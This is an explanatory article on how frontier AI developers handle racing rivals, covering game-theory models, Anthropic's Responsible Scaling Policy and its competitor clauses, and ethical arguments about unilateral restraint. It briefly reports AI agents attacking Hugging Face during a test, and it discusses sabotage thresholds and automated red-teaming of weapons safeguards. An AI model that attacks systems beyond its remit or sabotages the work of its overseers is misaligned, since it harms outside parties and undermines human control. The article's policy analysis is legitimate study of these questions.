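# How a frontier AI developer should act when its rivals are racing

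## The choice facing a frontier AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company whose most capable models are at or near the best in the world. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the clearest examples. Every few months, such a company and its rivals each decide how fast to build their next model. The decision becomes hard when the company believes that building at full speed is dangerous but expects its rivals to do it anyway. It can race, developing capabilities as fast as possible to avoid falling behind, or it can practise unilateral restraint, which means slowing or pausing development, or withholding a model, without assurance that the others will do the same.

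Anthropic has described its own situation in nearly these terms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower capability gains across the industry. One of his reasons was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. The other was an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test. He proposed slowing capability gains enough for safety work to keep up, which does not require a halt. But the only step he committed Anthropic to taking on its own was admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access to its systems and practices. Limits on speed would have to wait for coordination among companies and governments.

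The next month Anthropic filed its prospectus for a public share offering. Mowshowitz (2026), in his commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic will not pace alone beyond the evaluators. He also read the prospectus as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei had named as his first worry.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories accepted that competitive pressure keeps any company from slowing down alone.

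### The competition in late 2026

Leads at the frontier are small and short-lived. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests into one capability scale. In September, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on that scale and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By late November, the two companies' best public models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, were tied at about 174, according to Parekh's *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026). If the two readings are comparable, the frontier gained about eight points in under three months, and OpenAI's two-point lead in September amounted to roughly three weeks of progress.

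Google is a stronger competitor than Parekh suggests in calling this a two-horse race. On a different ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in late October, according to t3n's *Anthropic legt nach* (2026). Anthropic regained first place in November, when Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That lead depends on running Fable at its most expensive setting. At the next setting down, the top models tie at 62, as Mowshowitz noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. All three companies released new flagship models within a ten-day period that month, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

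Which model leads also depends on the task. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reproduced figures published with Fable 5.2's release. Fable scored 69.9% on a coding test, compared with 61.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon, but 51.4% on a test of business workflows, compared with Gemini's 53.9%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across eleven fields but found it poor at software engineering. Ranking first on an index also doesn't make a model a dependable worker. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

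Meta and several Chinese companies are close behind, and some of them publish open models that anyone can download. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail closed ones by about four months. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue.

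### What a lead is worth

Anthropic's accounts give the best public view of how much revenue a frontier developer has at stake. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Azhar's *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (2026) and Yeni Şafak both report from the filing that more than 80% of current revenue comes from models six months old or less. A six-month pause would not necessarily cost Anthropic 80% of its sales, because customers leave an old Claude model partly because a newer one exists, and many would stay if there were no newer Claude. The cost would depend on how many switched to a rival's newer model instead.

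Customers could leave quickly. They paid for 83% of first-half revenue by use rather than by subscription, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026), which also reported the analyst Henry Blodget's calculation that monthly growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September. Mowshowitz links the weak third quarter to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals', though he also mentions claims of a seasonal lull. The episode is evidence that falling behind slows a company's growth, but Anthropic was still growing, and nobody has yet seen a company fail because it fell behind.

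Fixed costs make slower growth harder to withstand. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, and it owes that money however its business performs. Yeni Şafak calculates that this equals nearly 13 years of revenue at the first-half pace. At the $81 billion annual rate that Parekh gives for November, it equals about five years. Anthropic also warned investors that its safety precautions might let less cautious rivals improve their models faster.

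Evidence on staff is much thinner. The researcher Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic for its safety reputation and later said, according to a second-hand report in The State of AI, that safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors move. This is only one case, but it suggests that restraint can attract staff as well as lose them. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) lists influence over standards and access to new markets among the rewards for reaching AGI first. Amodei argues that a careful company that succeeds commercially can also make its rivals compete on safety.

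### Three versions of the game

In a simple game-theory model of the choice, two companies, A and B, each decide once whether to slow down or race, without seeing the other's decision. Each score below is how much a company values that outcome, which can include its concern for everyone else's safety as well as its profits. A's score comes first in each cell.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
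| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A company's best reply is the option with the highest payoff for it, given what the other does. If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. Racing is A's best reply in both cases, and it is also B's, because B's payoffs are the same. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which each player's choice is a best reply to the others', and the only one here is for both to race. This game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each company gets 2 in equilibrium when both would get 3 by slowing together.

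Now suppose that a company racing alone would probably cause a catastrophe that harms the company itself. Its payoff then falls from 4 to 2.5.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Slowing is now the best reply to a rival that slows, but racing is still the best reply to one that races, so it is an equilibrium for both companies to slow and also for both to race. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each company will slow if it is sure enough that the other will. With these scores, slowing is the better choice only if the chance that the rival slows is above two in three. A shared catastrophe would presumably hurt the slower company too, and if that lowers its score from 1 to 0, the threshold rises to four in five.

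For the third version, put the 4 back and suppose instead that the disaster comes when both race, so that the 2s become 0.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The game is now chicken, in which each company's best reply is to race if its rival slows and to slow if its rival races. In the two stable outcomes, one company races and the other slows, and each wants the other to slow. A company that can convince its rival that it will never slow down wins, unless the rival has done the same.

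Much of the dispute over unilateral restraint is about which of these tables describes the companies' situation. Axios calls it a classic prisoner's dilemma. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee whom Axios quotes, compares rapid AI self-improvement to a runaway nuclear reaction and wants everyone to slow down together to survive, which is closer to the assurance game. Abraham and colleagues model two countries rather than two companies. In their model, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain from getting ahead exceeds the shared harm from haste, and an assurance game if it doesn't. Chicken cannot arise, because they assume that one racer is enough to bring on the whole danger. The game is chicken only if a second racer makes things a good deal worse.

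The two companies may also have different payoffs. Suppose A fears catastrophe and scores racing alone at 2.5, while B does not fear it and scores racing alone at 4. B will then race whatever A does, so A's best reply is to race too, despite its fear.

### Who bears the danger

All three tables involve an external cost, which is a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it. Suppose racing earns a company $10 billion and adds $100 billion of expected damage, spread so widely that the company and its owners bear only $1 billion of it. The company comes out $9 billion ahead and the rest of the world $99 billion behind. A company that considers only its own gains and losses will race in this case, even if it judges the danger correctly. The situation becomes an assurance game only when the company's own share of the damage, or its concern for the damage to others, is large enough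 to offset the prize.

Discussing Anthropic's share sale in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School made the related point that investors fund the race, while its consequences may fall on society. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Its legal form gives it some room to consider harm to outsiders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Its directors decide how much weight to give each.

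Hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 2% a year for five years gives a total risk of about 9.6%. If a slowdown halves the hazard to 1% but stretches the dangerous period to ten years, the total risk is still about 9.6%. Slowing down makes the world safer only if the work done in the extra time reduces the hazard by a larger factor than the delay lengthens the dangerous period. Amodei accepts that he has to show this. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment (making AI systems act as intended), but that an extra year or two of study could now reduce the danger greatly.

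The other distinction is between total risk, which is all the risk a model poses, and marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what would exist without it. Imagine three companies selling equally capable models, any of which would let a hacker do the same damage. If one company withdraws its model, the hacker uses another, so the marginal risk of each model is close to zero. If all three withdraw, the danger disappears. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its own model adds almost no risk, even though the three models together create all of it. Anthropic warned investors that other developers might not take comparable precautions, in which case its own could not remove all of the danger, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

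The gaps between leading models are narrow in late 2026, so a developer can plausibly claim that a model poses low marginal risk if it only matches what is already on sale. The claim is weaker for the leading company, because nobody else offers the same dangerous abilities while its lead lasts. The claim also leaves out any effect the release has in spurring rivals on.

### Two ways to judge the same choice

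Suppose the prisoner's dilemma is the right table and company A is confident that B will race. Should A slow down?

One way to answer is to judge A's choice by its results, given what its rivals will in fact do. Under this actual-conduct standard, A should race, because racing yields 2 and slowing yields 1. The alternative is a collective standard, which judges A by the rule that all developers ought to follow together. Both companies slowing (3) is better than both racing (2), so the right rule is to slow, and A should follow it even though B will not.

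The two standards differ on whether B's expected misconduct changes what A ought to do. This difference doesn't depend on A being selfish. Suppose A cares only about the safety of the world and believes that B would be careless if left in front. A may then score slowing alone at 1 out of concern for the world, and the actual-conduct standard still favours racing.

How often they conflict depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, they conflict whatever B does. In the assurance game, they conflict only if B races, so credible evidence that B will slow would resolve the conflict. In chicken, both favor A slowing if B races, but they conflict if B slows, because A could then gain by racing ahead.

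These disagreements have led to four positions on what a frontier developer should do. The first is that it should treat its rivals' conduct as fixed and choose whatever then leads to the best results, whether that is racing or slowing. The second is that it should keep to the pace that every developer ought to keep, even if no other developer does. The third is that it should try to change what its rivals do, either by slowing down as an example or by making a conditional commitment, which is a promise to slow if stated conditions hold, such as rivals verifiably doing the same. The fourth is that it should keep competing. Its supporters argue that a company that slows alone gives up its lead for little or no gain in safety, and that only a common rule binding every developer can safely slow the race.

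## The case for judging a developer against what its rivals actually do

Suppose a frontier developer decides that it cannot make its next model safe in time and stops work on it, but its rivals carry on. Customers, investors and researchers move to them, and before long the most capable models all come from companies that take fewer precautions. Under the actual-conduct standard, the developer should compare this outcome with what would happen if it carried on too, not with a world in which everybody stops.

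Anthropic made this argument company policy in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It argued that society should care about the combined risk from all developers. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others went ahead without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

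The argument assumes that it matters whether a careful or a careless company builds the most capable systems. That would be true if, as Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the chance that AI leads to disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that this chance is fixed.

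### A careful firm and a careless one

A careful firm and a careless firm are each trying to build a very powerful AI system. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if the careful firm gets there first and 30% if the careless one does. They are equally likely to be first, so the overall risk is 20%.

If the careful firm quits, all the remaining risk comes from the rival. If the rival carries on as before, the total risk rises from 20% to 30%. But with no one left to beat, the rival may slow down and take more care. Quitting makes the world safer only if this brings the rival's risk below 20%.

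More generally, let *p* be the chance that the careful firm is first, *c* its risk and *r* the rival's risk. While both compete, the overall risk is *pc* + (1 − *p*)*r*. Quitting helps only if the rival's risk then falls by more than *p*(*r* − *c*), which is the careful firm's chance of winning multiplied by its advantage in safety. In the example, this threshold is half of 20 points, or ten. It would be two points if the firm had only a one in ten chance of being first. The argument for staying in the race is therefore strong for a leader that is much more careful than its rivals, but it becomes weak if the firm will probably lose.

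A firm can also slow down without quitting. Suppose the careful firm slows enough to halve its own risk from 10% to 5%, but its chance of being first drops from 50% to 30%. If the rival's risk stays at 30%, the overall risk rises from 20% to 22.5%. The slowdown lowers the overall risk only if it also brings the rival's risk below about 26%.

All these figures assume that only the first system matters, which might be true if the winner could protect everyone from later systems. If each firm's system is a separate source of danger, with independent risks of 10% for the careful firm and 30% for its rival, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 37%. If the careful firm quits, the chance falls to 30%, even if the rival changes nothing.

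Much therefore depends on whether the careful firm's system replaces the careless one or is added to it. In late 2026, the leading companies' models are on sale side by side, which looks more like addition. A careful company can then do good only by making its rivals safer, for example through research they can use or standards they feel obliged to match. In the example, it would have to reduce the rival's risk from 30% to about 22% to offset the risk it adds.

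### The theory of the second best

Economists know that doing the right thing in one respect can make matters worse when other things are wrong. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster's *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) proved that when one condition of an ideal outcome can't be met, it is in general no longer best to meet the others.

For example, a monopolist might sell a product that pollutes. Each unit costs $2 to make and does $3 of damage to the neighbours. The price buyers will pay starts at $10 and falls by $1 with each unit sold. The table shows output and the net benefit to everyone, after subtracting production costs and damage, with and without competition and a pollution tax.

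| | No tax | $3 tax per unit |
|---|---|---|
| **Monopoly** | 4 units, $12.00 | 2.5 units, $9.38 |
| **Competition** | 8 units, $8.00 | 5 units, $12.50 |

The best outcome needs both competition and the tax, but introducing only one of them to an untaxed monopoly does harm. Competition alone doubles output and pollution because it removes the high price that was holding both down. The tax alone reduces output that was already slightly too low.

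A developer's restraint may work in the same way. Pausing until safeguards are ready could be the right rule if every developer followed it, but could do harm if only one did. Lipsey and Lancaster's result removes the presumption that a company should do its part of the ideal plan regardless of what others do, but someone still has to work out whether pausing alone would do harm in the actual case. A company with careless rivals might also do best to be more cautious than it would be in an ideal world, for instance by spending more on defences against attacks that use its rivals' models.

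### From the 2023 promise to version 3.0

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, credits it as the first framework of its kind and counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, each of which matched a level of capability with the safeguards it required. Anthropic would pause if a model was going to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready.

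This was close to the collective standard, because it hardly depended on what rivals did. The 2023 exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In the second version, in October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, it would also put significant effort into making the case for regulation to the US government. Williams and Freund conclude that the whole promise was conditional in principle, though the condition was in a footnote and many people took the promise to be binding. Whether Anthropic broke its word by dropping the promise is a separate dispute.

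Version 3.0 replaced the single list of promises with one list of what Anthropic will do alone and another of what it thinks every developer should do. The table summarises both lists as they stood in July 2026, after several revisions. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model.

| What AI systems can do | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for all developers |
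|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its current safeguards, ASL-3, or improve on them | Make a strong case that neither products nor stolen weights will make individuals or small teams much more dangerous |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new types | Apply safeguards at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same case for well-funded groups, probably with security that can stop state-level thieves |
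| Sabotage important work inside companies or governments | Publish what it knows about its models' abilities and tendencies, and how it monitors them | Make a strong case that models won't commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish the results | Make a strong case that covers users backed by leading states, the company's own staff and the models themselves |

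Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations on known weapons and sabotage but does not guarantee it. Its plans differ most from its recommendations on new weapons and automated research, where protection would cost the most. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 removed that requirement and kept only a much higher threshold for automated research.

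Williams and Freund identify a less obvious change in Anthropic's default. It used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two rules might often lead to the same decision if Anthropic knew everything about its rivals, but it usually doesn't. When the evidence is unclear, only the old rule keeps the stronger safeguards in place.

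### What Appendix A requires

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026. Its Appendix A contains three promises about Anthropic's rivals. Two of them can require a delay, and both apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic can judge this by whether its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It can also judge it by whether AI progress has reached twice its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and whether automation plausibly caused much of the increase.

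Anthropic may be near this threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. But in July, Anthropic said the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools only keep progress from slowing. Comparing progress with and without AI help can't by itself show that overall progress has doubled.

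**Anthropic in the lead.** This clause applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and deployment for as long as that takes. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The policy sets no minimum length for a significant lead and doesn't define "soon", so Anthropic decides both. Since the best models of late 2026 are only weeks apart, Anthropic may never have a lead it considers significant, and any delay under this clause could be short.

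**Competitors have strong safety measures.** The second clause applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can. If even one such competitor cannot make that case, the duty does not apply. Anthropic is promising to slow if the others slow, as in the assurance game described earlier. If every developer adopted the same clause while none had strong safeguards, the clause would not require any of them to act first.

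Under "general upleveling", if a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. This applies to all models, but Anthropic doesn't promise to delay anything while it catches up.

No clause in Anthropic's policy requires a delay when the company is level with its rivals and at least one of them is careless, though Anthropic wrote version 3.0 of the policy to deal with that situation. Since April, the policy has included a statement that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing even where no clause applies, which leaves the decision to the company.

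Anthropic has since used that freedom. On 30 November, Amodei said that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, though Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. It plans a separate policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

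Whatever its rivals do, Anthropic promises to keep the ASL-3 safeguards and to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also promises to hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check that it has followed its own procedures. The company keeps a public list of safety goals too, but describes them as targets it will grade itself on. One goal was to build an automated system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside researchers it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company judged this goal met in October, almost three months early.

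### Karnofsky's defence and GovAI's analysis

Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the work on version 3.0, has defended the change at length. He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He wanted them to push companies into building safeguards and to give regulators tested practices to copy, and he denies that a voluntary pause was ever a main goal.

Karnofsky thinks the old promise had become unworkable. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and the company would then have needed protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no way to achieve this in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same. The promise also gave staff a reason to conclude that a model fell short of a threshold, because the opposite conclusion would have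 required such drastic steps. He prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable. His main example is the ASL-3 work on stopping users from tricking models into helping with weapons, where he believes Anthropic would have achieved less without the policy.

Karnofsky also expects that a pause wouldn't work as a warning. In the political climate of early 2026, he thought, outsiders would have considered Anthropic deluded, and its rivals would have found it easier to raise money and hire. He argues that the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model, because some companies close behind the frontier would see a pause as an opportunity. Rivals would also take that opportunity in a prisoner's dilemma, so the model fails only if some of these companies wouldn't want to slow down even if all of them did so together, which seems to be what Karnofsky has in mind.

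He thinks pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, but that nobody can yet describe those circumstances well enough to make a promise about them. He regards Appendix A as a signal of Anthropic's intentions, not a solution to the coordination problem.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which meant falling behind; kept it and used the exception, which would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding; or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They value the new risk reports, which also cover some models that the company uses only internally.

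They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps a response from regulators. They don't expect the same reaction if Anthropic instead publishes a report in which it admits the risk is high and defends the release anyway. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They think Anthropic could have made more promises on its own, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

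They add that, by Anthropic's own logic, a company that blames a collective action problem should be campaigning harder for rules that bind everyone. Amodei has since moved in that direction, and his November essay proposes principles for legislation.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2025, OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

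Like Anthropic's 2024 policy, OpenAI's started with strong safeguards that the company could relax if a rival behaved badly. OpenAI set stricter conditions for relaxing them than Anthropic did, including a minimum standard relative to the rival.

That wording may no longer describe OpenAI's rules. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework by August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the highest danger level for cyberattacks. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%, which gives some idea of how much computing a less careful developer saves by going without it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews that a model must pass before each new stage of training or release, and acknowledged that the company's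 new requirements slow its releases.

Google DeepMind was less specific in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which it has since revised. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that they would protect society only if all the relevant companies provided similar protection. It warned that its own adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted them too, but it did not specify how many rivals would have to fail to do so, or what it would do regardless. A year later, Anthropic made a similar distinction between its own plans and its recommendations.

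### Can a firm judge its own carefulness?

In the two-firm example, the careful firm knew that its own risk was 10% and its rival's was 30%. A real company has to estimate both numbers, and its money and pride are at stake in the answer. If the careful firm's risk is really 25%, the overall risk with both firms competing is 27.5%, and quitting helps if the rival's risk then falls by more than 2.5 points, rather than the more than ten points required before.

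Competing can also make a careful company less careful. If keeping up raises its own risk to 20%, the overall risk is 25%, and a fall of more than five points is enough. The company should therefore base its estimate on the level of care it can maintain while racing, which may be well below what it would manage at its own pace.

Karnofsky's account shows how weak such estimates are. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping people make weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that can't settle that question about its own models can't have much confidence in a comparison with a rival's future system.

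Outsiders could do the judging instead. In October, Anthropic agreed to have METR assess its models and safety practices. Its own policy requires much less. It makes outside review of a risk report compulsory only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed significant information from the public version, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of its directors, asks for it. Williams and Freund describe the result as Anthropic grading its own homework. Outside assessors would also need to examine Anthropic's rivals, because the case for staying in the race depends on the difference between Anthropic and them.

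### When every firm makes the same argument

OpenAI also presents itself as a careful company. In its November account, it described pausing training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. Its staff could use Anthropic's reasoning with the two companies' roles swapped.

Suppose each of two firms believes that its own risk is 10% and the other's is 30%, when the true figure for both is 20%. Each calculates that quitting would raise the overall risk from 20% to 30%, so both stay. Suppose also that either firm, without a rival, would take enough extra care to lower its risk to 15%. Then the world would be safer if one of them quit.

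One reply is that an argument can be sound even if a careless company misuses it. Two companies can't both be the more careful one, and evidence about their safeguards can help show which is. But that evidence helps only if the companies, or someone with power over them, will act on it.

Defenders of the argument can also accept that everyone will race if everyone follows it, and conclude that only a common rule will help. Anthropic takes this position, which is why it still publishes recommendations that it won't promise to follow alone. This means a company can use the actual-conduct standard to decide what to do while the race lasts, but companies can't end the race by following it.

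In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's rivals are racing towards superintelligence partly because Anthropic is, so Anthropic cannot treat their speed as fixed. He adds that Amodei himself admits a company can set an example on safety from second place. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its speed and keep much of its influence. This objection is compatible with the actual-conduct standard, since a company that judges its choice by the results has to count the effect on its rivals, though the size of that effect is an empirical question.

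### Lowering standards step by step

Competitor clauses could also lower standards over time. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, with company A at 9, B at 6 and C at 3, and each company may relax its safeguards as long as they stay stronger than those of a less careful rival. If B drops to 4, which is still above C, A can then drop to 5 and stay above B. Both would have followed their rules, but their safeguards would now be close to those of the least careful company in the industry.

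OpenAI's 2025 condition that a change must not meaningfully increase overall risk would slow this process but might not stop it, because each company can measure the increase against a level of risk that its rivals have just raised. If twenty releases each add half a percentage point of risk, each increase looks minor, but the total is ten points.

A fixed baseline prevents some of this. When Anthropic assesses whether a model can replace the experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, it compares the model with a world where the best AI dates from about 2023, so rivals' later models can't make Anthropic's look harmless. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is low. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because its own marginal risk is low, it must publish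 how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation.

But the 2023 baseline only determines whether a model has crossed the threshold. Once it has, Anthropic can still argue that the marginal risk is small. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, but no outside body has to agree.

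## The case for holding to the standard everyone should follow

Anthropic's policy recommends safeguards for every developer, but Anthropic doesn't promise to meet all of them while careless rivals keep pace with it. Supporters of the collective standard object that if it is wrong for all developers to build dangerous systems at full speed, it is wrong for each of them, and a rival's misconduct doesn't excuse it.

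Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 for roughly this reason. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and images. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought staff at Anthropic understood the danger but believed they had to beat their rivals because none would be as responsible. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

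Coxon objected to a private company taking the risk at all, not to carelessness at Anthropic. He called the race "an arrogant gamble", according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he expected competitive pressure to lead to cut corners.

### Stopping alone or banning it for everyone

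Few of the best-known critics ask one company to stop while the others carry on. One exception is Guido Reichstadter, who began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in September 2025 and called on the company to stop work that he considered reckless. Michael Trazzi, who fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office that month, asked only that the company commit to halting frontier development if the other leading developers agreed to do the same.

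Other campaigners want a ban that covers everybody. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it.

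Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also want a worldwide ban. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They propose a treaty that would put large collections of AI chips under international monitoring. If they are right, a careful company is hardly safer than a careless one, so the world loses little when the careful company quits. But it also gains little, because any developer that carries on can cause the same catastrophe, so they ask for a ban that covers every developer.

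Coxon also wants everyone to slow down. He called for coordination between companies and suggested that a temporary pause on improving capabilities might be necessary, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, which gives a fuller account of his post, adds that he was hopeful about agreements on pace between US companies but saw no sign that the world was on course to prevent a global race. He still blamed each company for taking part. These views are consistent, because someone can think that only a common rule would remove the danger and also that each company does wrong by adding to it in the meantime.

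### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar choice in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good they produce, would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this answer left out the special responsibility each person has for what he does himself.

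Jonathan Glover examined the excuse more closely in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his best-known example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit takes one villager's bowl, each plainly harms somebody. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice what any single bandit took, but all the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that people should count a harm too small to notice as a fraction of the total harm, not as zero.

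The expected harm from a single AI release can be large even when the added risk is so small that a company might call it negligible. With about eight billion people alive, raising the chance of human extinction by one in ten thousand amounts to 800,000 expected deaths.

Glover's principle doesn't fully answer the excuse that someone else will do it anyway. If one bandit had stayed at home and another had taken his beans, the villagers would have been just as hungry. Glover accepted that, judged by consequences alone, the excuse can succeed when a replacement would do exactly the same. But he thought people often overlook side effects that make the excuse fail, such as the encouragement one person's participation gives to others.

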